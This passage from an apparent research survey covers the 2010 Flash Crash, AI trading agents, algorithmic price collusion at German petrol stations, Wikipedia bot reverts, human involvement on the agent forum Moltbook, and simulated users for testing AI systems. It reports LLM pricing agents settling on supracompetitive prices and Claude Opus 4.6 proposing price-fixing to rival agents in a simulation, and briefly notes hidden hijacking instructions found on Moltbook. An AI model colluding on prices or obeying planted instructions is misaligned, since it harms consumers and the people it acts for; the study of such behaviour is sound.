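Programs have traded shares, set prices and edited encyclopedia articles among people for years, and almost everything they did left a timestamped record. The records cover longer periods, larger groups and higher stakes than any paid experiment. But nobody assigned the programs at random, and researchers can't rerun the events, so they have to infer causes from a single history, often without knowing which actions came from a program.

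In their review, Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish several ways machines change a group's results. Machines act differently from people, which affects the results even when nobody knows they are there. People treat machines differently from other people, and machines also interact with one another. Contact with machines, or just the suspicion of it, can also change how people treat each other. An experimenter can vary one of these at a time, as Verginer and colleagues did with the labels on their bots, but in a record they are mixed together.

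### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back within four minutes, and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*).

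The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released their findings on 30 September in a report listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). They traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Prices had been falling all day and buyers were becoming scarce when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it finished in about 20 minutes. The company had sold that many contracts in a day once before, but that sale took more than five hours because it used methods that took account of price and time.

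| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:42 to 2:45 | The E-mini loses nearly 5% |
| 2:45:28 | The program has sold about 35,000 contracts; orders to buy are below 1% of their level that morning; the exchange halts trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini begins to recover |
| 2:49 | Accenture trades at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

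The 9% rule made the program sell faster when trading volume rose, and its own sales could raise that volume. A contract may change hands many times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it, and every resale counts as volume. If each contract the program sells adds n contracts to that minute's volume, counting the resales, it leads the program to sell another 0.09n contracts in the next minute. The program's sales then grow from minute to minute if n is above about 11. The two booksellers' prices grew through the same kind of feedback.

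The threshold of 11 is only an illustration, but the official report describes heavy reselling. In 14 seconds just before the halt, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, so high volume was a poor sign that many people wanted to buy.

### Fast traders who behaved as usual

In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before it. They used the earlier days to pick out accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much. They called the 16 most active high-frequency traders and the others, about 190 on an average day, market makers. They then compared the change in each group's holdings every second with recent changes in price.

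While prices fell, the relationship between prices and holdings changed significantly for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so neither could have absorbed the selling. In the 13 minutes before the halt, among investors who did not plan to reverse their trades that day, sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than buyers bought.

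An inspector who had tested the high-frequency traders on 3, 4 and 5 May would therefore have seen roughly the same responses as on 6 May, but no crash. The difference on 6 May was the sell order they met. This conclusion has limits. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and a test on so little data can miss a real change. High-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the halt, while prices dropped further.

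Most of the excess went to traders who probably bought E-minis and immediately sold the matching shares or funds. Such trades, known as arbitrage, keep prices in different markets in line, and here they also spread the selling to the stock market. A third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, presents suggestive evidence that arbitrage then broke down, leaving a large seller with buyers in only one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were the first to crash.

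### The dispute over the cause

In 2015 the US government blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. It accused him of spoofing, or placing large orders to mislead others, with no intention of trading. Sarao's alleged orders were offers to sell at prices somewhat above the market price. Experts for the government argued that many such orders together push prices down even if nobody accepts them.

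Kirilenko and colleagues could not have checked this, because their data contain only completed trades. Aldrich and colleagues examined the orders themselves, timed to the millisecond. Offers to sell piled up in the hour before the crash, but only far from the current price. On the days they sampled, imbalances that far away had little or no relation to later price changes. They conclude that Sarao's orders probably did not cause the crash and that Sarao could not have foreseen it in any case. But they concede that nobody could rule out afterwards that some trading programs tracked distant orders and drove slower investors away as a result. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016, but the plea does not establish that the orders caused the crash.

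The mutual fund's role in the crash is also disputed. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would execute immediately. If so, the program only waited for buyers, which makes it less likely to have caused the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from the fund company, found that half of the program's sell orders were the type that would execute immediately.

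Even if analysts agreed completely on who traded what, they would still not fully know what caused the crash. They do not have the code of the programs that were trading that day, and they cannot rerun the afternoon without the fund or without Sarao. The closest substitute is a similar day, 9 August 2011. Prices then followed much the same path for most of the hour that Aldrich and colleagues compared, and the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day, but there was no crash. A forecaster who relied on falling prices and heavy message traffic would have warned of a crash on both days.

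In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the probability of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up other people's orders to slower investors who trade on what shares are worth. Regulators who tracked that ratio might learn when a crash was more likely, but not exactly when it would happen.

### Stopping a fall without knowing what started it

The Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades stopped the fall without needing to settle any of this. Many investors leave stop orders, instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and set off another. The exchange's software checked whether a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points, or about half a percent. If so, it halted trading for five seconds. Traders could still send, change and cancel orders, and an auction then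 set the price at which trading resumed. The rule uses a price and a threshold, so it works the same way whether the selling comes from a mutual fund, a spoofer or a typing error.

The E-mini began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed. The official report credits the halt, but Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that reports of trades in a fund tracking the same index had been arriving later and later since the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have stopped buying because they did not trust the prices on their screens, and come back when the labels showed that the reports were late. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and they accept that the halt may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

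A halt of this kind also limits only one sudden jump in one market, so much of the damage can still happen. The E-mini had already lost nearly 5% when the halt began. More than three minutes later, Accenture's shares fell to one cent, because no similar rule covered individual stocks. Regulators introduced one within weeks. An official advisory committee thought the five-second halt had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

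Traders can also react to the rule itself. In January 2016 China began to pause share trading for 15 minutes whenever a leading index moved by 5%, and to close the market for the day if the move reached 7%. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended it. Investors had apparently hurried to sell before a halt could stop them. A halt can work without anyone predicting what will trigger it, but whoever sets the threshold still has to predict how people will behave as the market approaches it.

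### Central banks on AI trading agents

Most programs trading in 2010 followed rules that people had written. Central banks are now considering what happens when trading firms use similar AI models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) raised the possibility that such firms would take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. In April 2026 its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told members of parliament that the Bank was using simulations and scenario analysis to test for herding by AI agents, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, which the Bank denied.

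Breeden later said that having a person approve everything an agent does would probably be unrealistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The same month Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. He also warned that agents could move deposits out of a troubled bank faster than the bank could respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

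These are warnings about what could happen, but there are also reasons to expect benefits. In experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, algorithmic traders made the people around them trade more rationally and reduced price bubbles. But in an online cryptocurrency market, people showed herding behaviour, buying after a bot bought.

Trading halts would also be less reliable if traders used similar models. A pause helps if it gives other buyers time to arrive, as it may have done in 2010. If most traders run on the same model, they could all reach the same conclusion during the pause and return with the same orders to sell. The Bank can look for this in its simulations, but the results depend on assumptions about how the agents respond. In the road game, a standard learning model predicted the wrong direction for the effect of publishing travel times.

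### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

Agents can also do harm by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent risks has three main types of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to act together; conflict, in which agents' goals clash; and collusion, in which agents cooperate at the expense of others. Pricing programs that learn not to undercut each other produce the effect of collusion even if no people discussed prices. The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors, including network effects, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics like those of the 2010 crash.

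Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues looked for this effect at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* later published. German stations must report price changes to the authorities as they happen, so researchers can follow prices almost minute by minute. The stations' use of pricing software is not public, so Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used it.

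Such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad and colleagues looked for signs of it in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it reacted to a rival. They used a statistical test to find the date when each measure shifted most sharply, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures shifted at about the same time. For example, a station would probably count if it went from four price changes a day to ten and, in the same month, began to respond to its rival's changes within minutes instead of hours.

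A station might also adopt software because competition nearby was already changing, and the effects of that change would then be wrongly attributed to the software. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software. A decision at a brand's headquarters is unlikely to depend on what one rival across the street is doing.

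Margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but did not rise at those without. In areas with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted and rose by about 28% if both did. If the margin on a litre was 8 cents, a 28% rise would add a little over 2 cents to the price. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted.

If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well. The delay fits programs gradually learning that price cuts bring retaliation, but it could also fit managers learning to use the software. The main weakness is that adoption remains a guess. A brand that reorganised its pricing by hand could produce the same patterns, and nobody outside the companies can check whether each station was classified correctly.

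A company that tried the software at one station while its rival still priced by hand would have found no effect on margins. The effect appeared only when local rivals used it too, which no single owner controlled.

With language models, the evidence comes mainly from simulated markets, where researchers at least know which software each seller uses. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first published in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level although their instructions did not mention collusion, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of those instructions affected how high the prices were. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed price-fixing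 to the agents running rival vending machines. An open proposal like that is easy to find in the agents' messages, whereas tacit coordination of the kind suspected at the petrol stations has to be inferred from the prices alone.

Collusion is a concern in financial markets too. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research suggesting that AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices are rising. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has also warned of collusion between trading agents.

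### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Researchers could not tell which petrol stations were using software, but bots on Wikipedia have labelled accounts. The dispute there is over what the bots' behaviour meant. The bots do routine work such as repairing links and undoing vandalism. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and three co-authors counted how often bots reverted one another over ten years in 13 language editions. A revert restores an earlier version of a page, cancelling the edits made since. On the English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while a person reverted other people about 3 times. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years. The paper treated these reverts as conflict, and newspapers wrote about bot wars.

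Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker repeated and extended the analysis later that year, and also read the edits and the short comments that bots attach to them. They concluded that the overwhelming majority of the supposed fights were routine and often cooperative work.

Redirects show how the misunderstanding arises. A redirect sends readers who look up one title to an article under another. When editors rename the article, a bot updates the redirect. If editors change the name back two years later, another bot points the redirect to the old title again. This restores an earlier version of the redirect page, so it counts as one bot reverting another. Both bots worked as intended, and any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article. Many other reverts came from a change in 2013, when Wikipedia moved the links between its language editions to a central database and bots removed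 links that earlier bots had added.

Geiger and Halfaker did find some real conflicts between bots, but they were rare. A forecaster could have used the original count of reverts to predict next month's reverts quite well under either interpretation. The two interpretations lead to different predictions about what happens if someone switches off one of the bots. If the bots were fighting, the page would settle on the other bot's version, but if they were maintaining a redirect, readers could be left with a broken link.

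### Posting rhythms on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and published manifestos against humanity. Many people thought this behaviour had emerged from AI agents talking to one another.

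Reports soon showed how much people could intervene on Moltbook. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed to have. The news site 404 Media reported that a security hole let people post directly as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. The Network Contagion Research Institute studied about 47,000 early posts and concluded that it was fundamentally unclear which ones people had written.

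Li tried to separate the two by timing. The agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at set intervals of four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore took the intervals between each agent's posts and calculated

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

where CoV stands for coefficient of variation. An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a CoV of 0.16. One with intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 10 and 24 hours has a CoV of 1.27.

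Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted at least five times, the minimum needed to classify an agent.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The 15.3% is therefore a share of the more active agents. It amounts to 2.7% of all agents in the data. Nothing is known about the 82% that posted too little.

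### How well timing identifies human involvement

Li did not know the true status of any agent, so could not check the classification directly. A simple calculation suggests it could be wrong in both directions. Suppose an autonomous agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The CoV of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − p). If it posts one time in four, its CoV is 0.87 and it falls into the unclear group. It would have to post more than three times in four to count as autonomous.

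A gap in service affects the measure even more. An agent with 19 intervals of exactly 4 hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for a site-wide outage, would have a CoV of 1.45. If the outage counts as an interval, the measure would place this perfectly regular agent in the human-influenced group.

Errors in the other direction are likely among agents with few posts. If someone makes an agent post five times at random moments, the four intervals between posts can look regular by chance. The probability of a CoV below 0.5 is between 13% and 20%, depending on which of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation is used. This risk falls quickly with more posts. People can also write scripts that post on a regular schedule, and these agents would look autonomous however many posts they made.

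Li mainly checks the classification against the outage that followed the discovery of the security hole. When the site came back, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as evidence that people were operating the irregular agents, since those people would be the first to notice that the site was back.

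The check is weaker than it seems. Elsewhere Li reports that regular agents were unusually common in the first days after the restart, and attributes this to their returning before the human operators did. The two explanations contradict each other. Li's times for the start and end of the outage are also about 68 hours apart, not 44. The other possible checks did not support the classification, because neither the content of an agent's posts nor the characteristics of its owner's Twitter account was significantly associated with the agent's rhythm. Li argues that these measures capture different aspects of human involvement. That may be true, but it leaves the timing measure without independent support.

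### Where the famous posts came from

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines to their first posts. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular rhythms, and none of the six themes began with an agent in the autonomous group. The first manifesto against humanity came from an agent in the unclear group, but the share of posts with this theme fell from 0.43% before the outage to 0.06% afterwards. Li concludes from this drop that the manifestos had depended on people.

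But all six themes became less common after the outage, and some of the decline may be fading novelty. The share of posts using the phrase "my human" fell from 17.2% to 4.4%, one of the largest drops. Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions to agents, which suggested sharing something they had helped their human with, rather than to people or emergence. Because this theme fell more steeply than talk of consciousness (10.2% to 4.0%), even though it came from the site's own instructions, a drop after the outage is not good evidence that people had been writing the posts.

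How a theme started also doesn't explain how it spread. A person may well have prompted the first post about consciousness, but Li counted 14,783 posts and comments on the subject. Agents responding to one another may have written some of them, and people copying a successful idea may have written others.

Much of the other activity on the site was less social than the headlines suggested. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li first collected, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. When one agent commented on another's posts, the other rarely commented in return. Li puts the rate at about 1% of such pairs, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks, but the data include only 11.6% of the site's comments, so some replies are missing.

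Li cites other studies that support the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues found that more than 93% of comments received no reply and that about a third of messages were copies of popular templates. Researchers at Simula found hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents in 2.6% of the content.

Unknown human involvement makes it harder to predict what AI agents will do together. Suppose that 12% of the posts on a site are about consciousness. Autonomous agents might write all the posts and choose the subject 12% of the time. Or people might dictate a fifth of the posts and choose the subject 40% of the time, while autonomous agents write the rest and choose it 5% of the time. If only agents posted from then on, the share would stay at 12% in the first case and drop to 5% in the second. A forecaster who fitted a response function to the public record could not tell which to expect. The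 site's operator could remove much of the doubt by recording whether a scheduled check or a person's command led to each post, though a person could still write the instructions that an agent follows on its schedule.

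## Testing AI systems against simulated people

Records of bots and people interacting exist only for systems that are already in use. To learn how a new system will work with people, a developer can recruit participants, but this takes time and may expose them to bad advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) needed almost eight weeks to collect 2,400 answers from 1,298 people in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. A language model simulating the participants works much faster and can repeat the test for every new version of the system.

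In a closed-loop test, the other actors react to what the system under test does. Recordings of old conversations are a poor substitute for real people in such a test because the recorded messages stay the same whatever the new system replies. A closed-loop test without real people therefore needs simulated people, which are models that take a human's place. A simulated person has to match both how people behave on average and how they react to the system. Suppose simulated customers ask for refunds as often as real ones, but real customers give up when an assistant asks a fourth question and simulated ones never do. The simulated customers would then be no use for choosing between an assistant that asks three questions and one that asks six.

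### Simulated users and real users

Bean and colleagues gave each participant a medical scenario, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked which conditions might explain it and what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models from 2024, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would. The researchers later repeated the test with GPT-4o playing the patients.

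| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People who consulted a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were worse at naming relevant conditions. Tests with simulated patients would not have revealed this. They also did not show which scenarios people found difficult, since the share of simulated patients who named a relevant condition in a scenario did not predict the share of people who did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas people's choices varied.

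In 16 of the 30 human conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in about 70% of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer.

In customer service, the gap is smaller. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent changes flight bookings and shop orders for a simulated customer. They had 451 people take the customer's place in the same 165 tasks. The agent, running on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models that played the customer made the agent look better than it did with people. These simulated customers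 gave all the details at once and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

The size of the gap also depends on how success is measured. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of their conversations that failed this check to be successful.

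An agent's average success rate can be similar with simulated customers and real people even when its results on particular groups of tasks differ widely. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shop tasks based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. They took three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, so the average was 50%. With people in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%, about 5 points lower, but the gap at each level averaged 15.1 points. The overall gap was smaller because the agent did better with people on some tasks and worse on others, and these differences partly cancelled out. It succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of attempts.

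Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues selected them. An agent that can complete a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, which would make the task look impossible. The selection of tasks cannot explain why the simulated customers represented some people better than others. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often.

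*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides more favourable evidence. It compared simulated and real users in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. When the simulators had profiles of users' backgrounds and message styles, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's. That may be enough to tell a strong assistant from a weak one, but not to separate two of similar quality.

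Making a simulated user more realistic is hard. Zhou and colleagues score simulators from 0 to 100 on their similarity to people. Two groups of people score about 93 when compared with each other, and the best of 31 simulators scored 76. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, because some of its habits became less like people's even though others became more like them.

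In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a simulator on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and coding tasks with a model prompted to act as the user, and 57.4% with the trained simulator. The comparison included no real users, so it does not show which score was closer to the one GPT-4o would get with them. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the same trained simulator resembled people less than most prompted models did, and it sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

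### Groups that match on average but not in their members

Simulated people can also stand in for a whole group. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated with LLM agents a large experiment in which people on a network played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. For each neighbour who cooperated, a player earned 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. Players earned nothing from neighbours who defected. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

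The researchers tried nine open language models on the grid and found very different levels of cooperation. They continued with Llama 4, which came closest to the human average, so some of its agreement with people comes from picking the best of nine models. As with people, cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell in the early rounds, then levelled off, and was similar on both networks.

| | People | Llama 4 agents |
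|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation, grid | 37% | 29% |
| Standard deviation between individuals, grid | 17 points | 7 points |
| Average cooperation, uneven network | 41% | 31% |
| Standard deviation between individuals, uneven network | 16 points | 15 points |

On the grid, the agents were far more alike than people were. For comparison, if identical agents each cooperated at random 29% of the time for 50 rounds, their cooperation rates would have a standard deviation of 6.4 points by chance alone. The agents varied more on the uneven network, perhaps because they had different numbers of neighbours.

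The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. People's cooperation rate changed roughly in a straight line as more of their neighbours cooperated, with separate lines for those who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. The agents' rates often changed more steeply. On the grid, agents that had just defected reacted in the opposite direction to people, and the cooperation rates of agents that had just cooperated were typically about 40 percentage points away from people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random made the group more varied but did not correct these reactions.

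These differences matter when something changes. Suppose people in a group cooperate 40% of the time, and a developer wants to know what will happen if bots that always cooperate make up a quarter of the group. Let x be the share of the whole group that cooperates. The table shows three kinds of simulated people that all match the current average.

| How the simulated people behave | Their cooperation now | Their cooperation with the bots |
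|---|---|---|
| 40% always cooperate and 60% never do | 40% | 40% |
| Each cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.5x | 40% | 52% |
| Each cooperates with probability 0.6 − 0.5x | 40% | 35% |

In the second row, the bots raise x, which makes people cooperate more and raises x further. In the third row, people take advantage of the bots. The developer could not tell which row is right from more data on the group's present average, and has to measure how individuals react or test the bots on some real people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues likewise conclude that a match at group level may support forecasts of the same average in similar conditions, but not forecasts of what an intervention will do.

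*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, mentioned earlier, gives another example. In its coordination game, between 2 and 17 players each submit a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone gets the same feedback, such as "too high by 25". With this feedback, groups of four to seven people took 8.7 rounds on average to reach the target, and groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned before answering took 8.1. Judged by the average alone, DeepSeek-V3 seems a good substitute for people.

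But on the way to the target, language-model groups tended to overcorrect their errors, while human groups tended to undercorrect. For every 10 points of error, human groups changed their total by 7.7 points on average and language-model groups by 13.9. At those rates, an error of 100 would shrink to 23 and then 5 for people. For language models, it would become an error of 39 in the other direction and then 15 in the original one. In groups of ten or more, 19% of human players kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate, whereas no language-model agent ever did this. People also needed fewer rounds as they played more games, while the models mostly did not improve.

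These were older models, and newer ones may be steadier. But testing an AI agent with simulated teammates like these could mislead a developer who intends it to work with people. An agent that waits for its teammates to settle and then corrects the remaining error would suit a human group, but it would never make that correction in a simulated group where everybody keeps moving.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

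Most simulated people are general-purpose language models prompted to behave like a person. Centaur is instead a version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, further trained to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained it on 160 experiments written out as text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people.

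The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur gave the choice a person actually made an average probability of 64% (geometric mean), compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that were not in its training data, including one with a new cover story, one with an extra option and one on logical reasoning.

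In these tests, Centaur saw a person's real earlier choices before predicting the next one. A simulated person must continue from its own choices instead, which is much harder. If somebody chooses option A for 55 rounds and then option B for 45, a rule that predicts the same choice as last time makes only one mistake in 99 predictions. But if the rule starts with A and has to continue from its own choices, it chooses A in every round.

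Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur has this weakness. In one task, option 1 gave a reward 80% of the time and option 2 gave one 20% of the time, until the two swapped after round 50. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. But when Centaur made the choices itself, it adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all, while Llama adapted more. The choices the models had to predict in this task came from a standard learning model rather than from people, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

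The two teams disagree about a second task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they find. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, when it made its own choices, earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better option and found no human-like effect of the number of rounds. Both can be right, since Centaur could earn about as much as people without responding to the number of rounds as they do.

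Centaur may also fail to understand an experiment's instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, apparently from patterns in the earlier choices. Its predictions were better with the real instructions, so it uses them to some extent. This matters to developers because a new AI system often changes what people are told while the task stays much the same, and Centaur's predictions may not reflect that change.

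Other critics object to Centaur as a model of the mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads to a model of behaviour without cognition. Namazova and colleagues point out that a test needs only behaviour. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, is useful although it does not model how proteins fold. But a simulator that reproduces behaviour for the wrong reasons is more likely to fail when the situation changes, so it needs more checks against people.

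Centaur has also passed one demanding test. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents invent theories of how people choose between two products, design experiments to tell the theories apart, and run those experiments only on Centaur. The researchers then tested the final two theories on ten experiments with people. The theories' predictions of the share of choices were typically off by 14 and 18 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two textbook theories the agents had started from. Theories that the same method had found using these ten human experiments were off by 13.

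Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator needs less accuracy to choose between theories than to estimate a number. If one theory predicts that 80% of people will pick a product and another predicts 40%, a simulator that answers 70% when the truth is 78% still selects the better theory. The same reasoning applies to comparing two AI assistants, as long as the simulator's errors do not favour one of them. Centaur also had favourable conditions, because the experiments resembled its training data and each choice was independent of the last. In conversations with an assistant, each choice usually depends on earlier ones.

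### Held-out partners

A developer who trains or adjusts an AI system with one simulated person may produce a system that works well only with that person. Developers can address this by training the system with one set of partners and scoring it with another, as researchers do when they test Centaur on participants whose data was not used to train it.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), an influential early example by Micah Carroll and colleagues, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with people. The researchers then split recordings of human players into two halves and fitted a model of a human player to each. They trained an agent with the first model and scored it with the second. This agent also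 worked better with real people than the agents trained with copies of themselves did.

Melting Pot, which Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2021, extended the idea to more than 80 test scenarios in which trained agents join groups of unfamiliar agents. The 2024 Concordia contest tested language-model agents in a similar way, using negotiations and shared problems described in text. Its organisers reported that agents were still far from cooperating reliably with new partners, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Results have been better in Overcooked, a game that depends more on understanding the surroundings. *High Volatility and Action Bias* cites work in which language models still performed well there with unfamiliar partners. The partners in the Melting Pot and Concordia tests were other programs, so a good score shows that an agent is flexible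 but not how it will do with people.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, checked their results with people. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after training on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the original assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, although its scores with that model had risen during training. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user beat the original 58.1% of the time.

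Swapping the assistants' simulated partners would have revealed the problem without human testers. The first assistant did much worse with the simulated user trained on real messages, while the second also did well with role-players it had not encountered before. This test is cheap enough to repeat for every version of an assistant. A larger simulated user produced a better assistant when that user was trained on real messages, but not when it was a role-player.

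Held-out partners are informative only to the extent that they differ from the training partners. Ten prompts for one language model produce ten partners with many of the same habits. A stronger test holds out a whole kind of partner, such as another family of models or a simulator built from different people's conversations. Even then, all the partners may share a fault. For example, if every simulated customer in the training and held-out sets gives its order number immediately, the test will not show how an assistant handles customers who have lost theirs.

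### Checking a simulator against a sample of people

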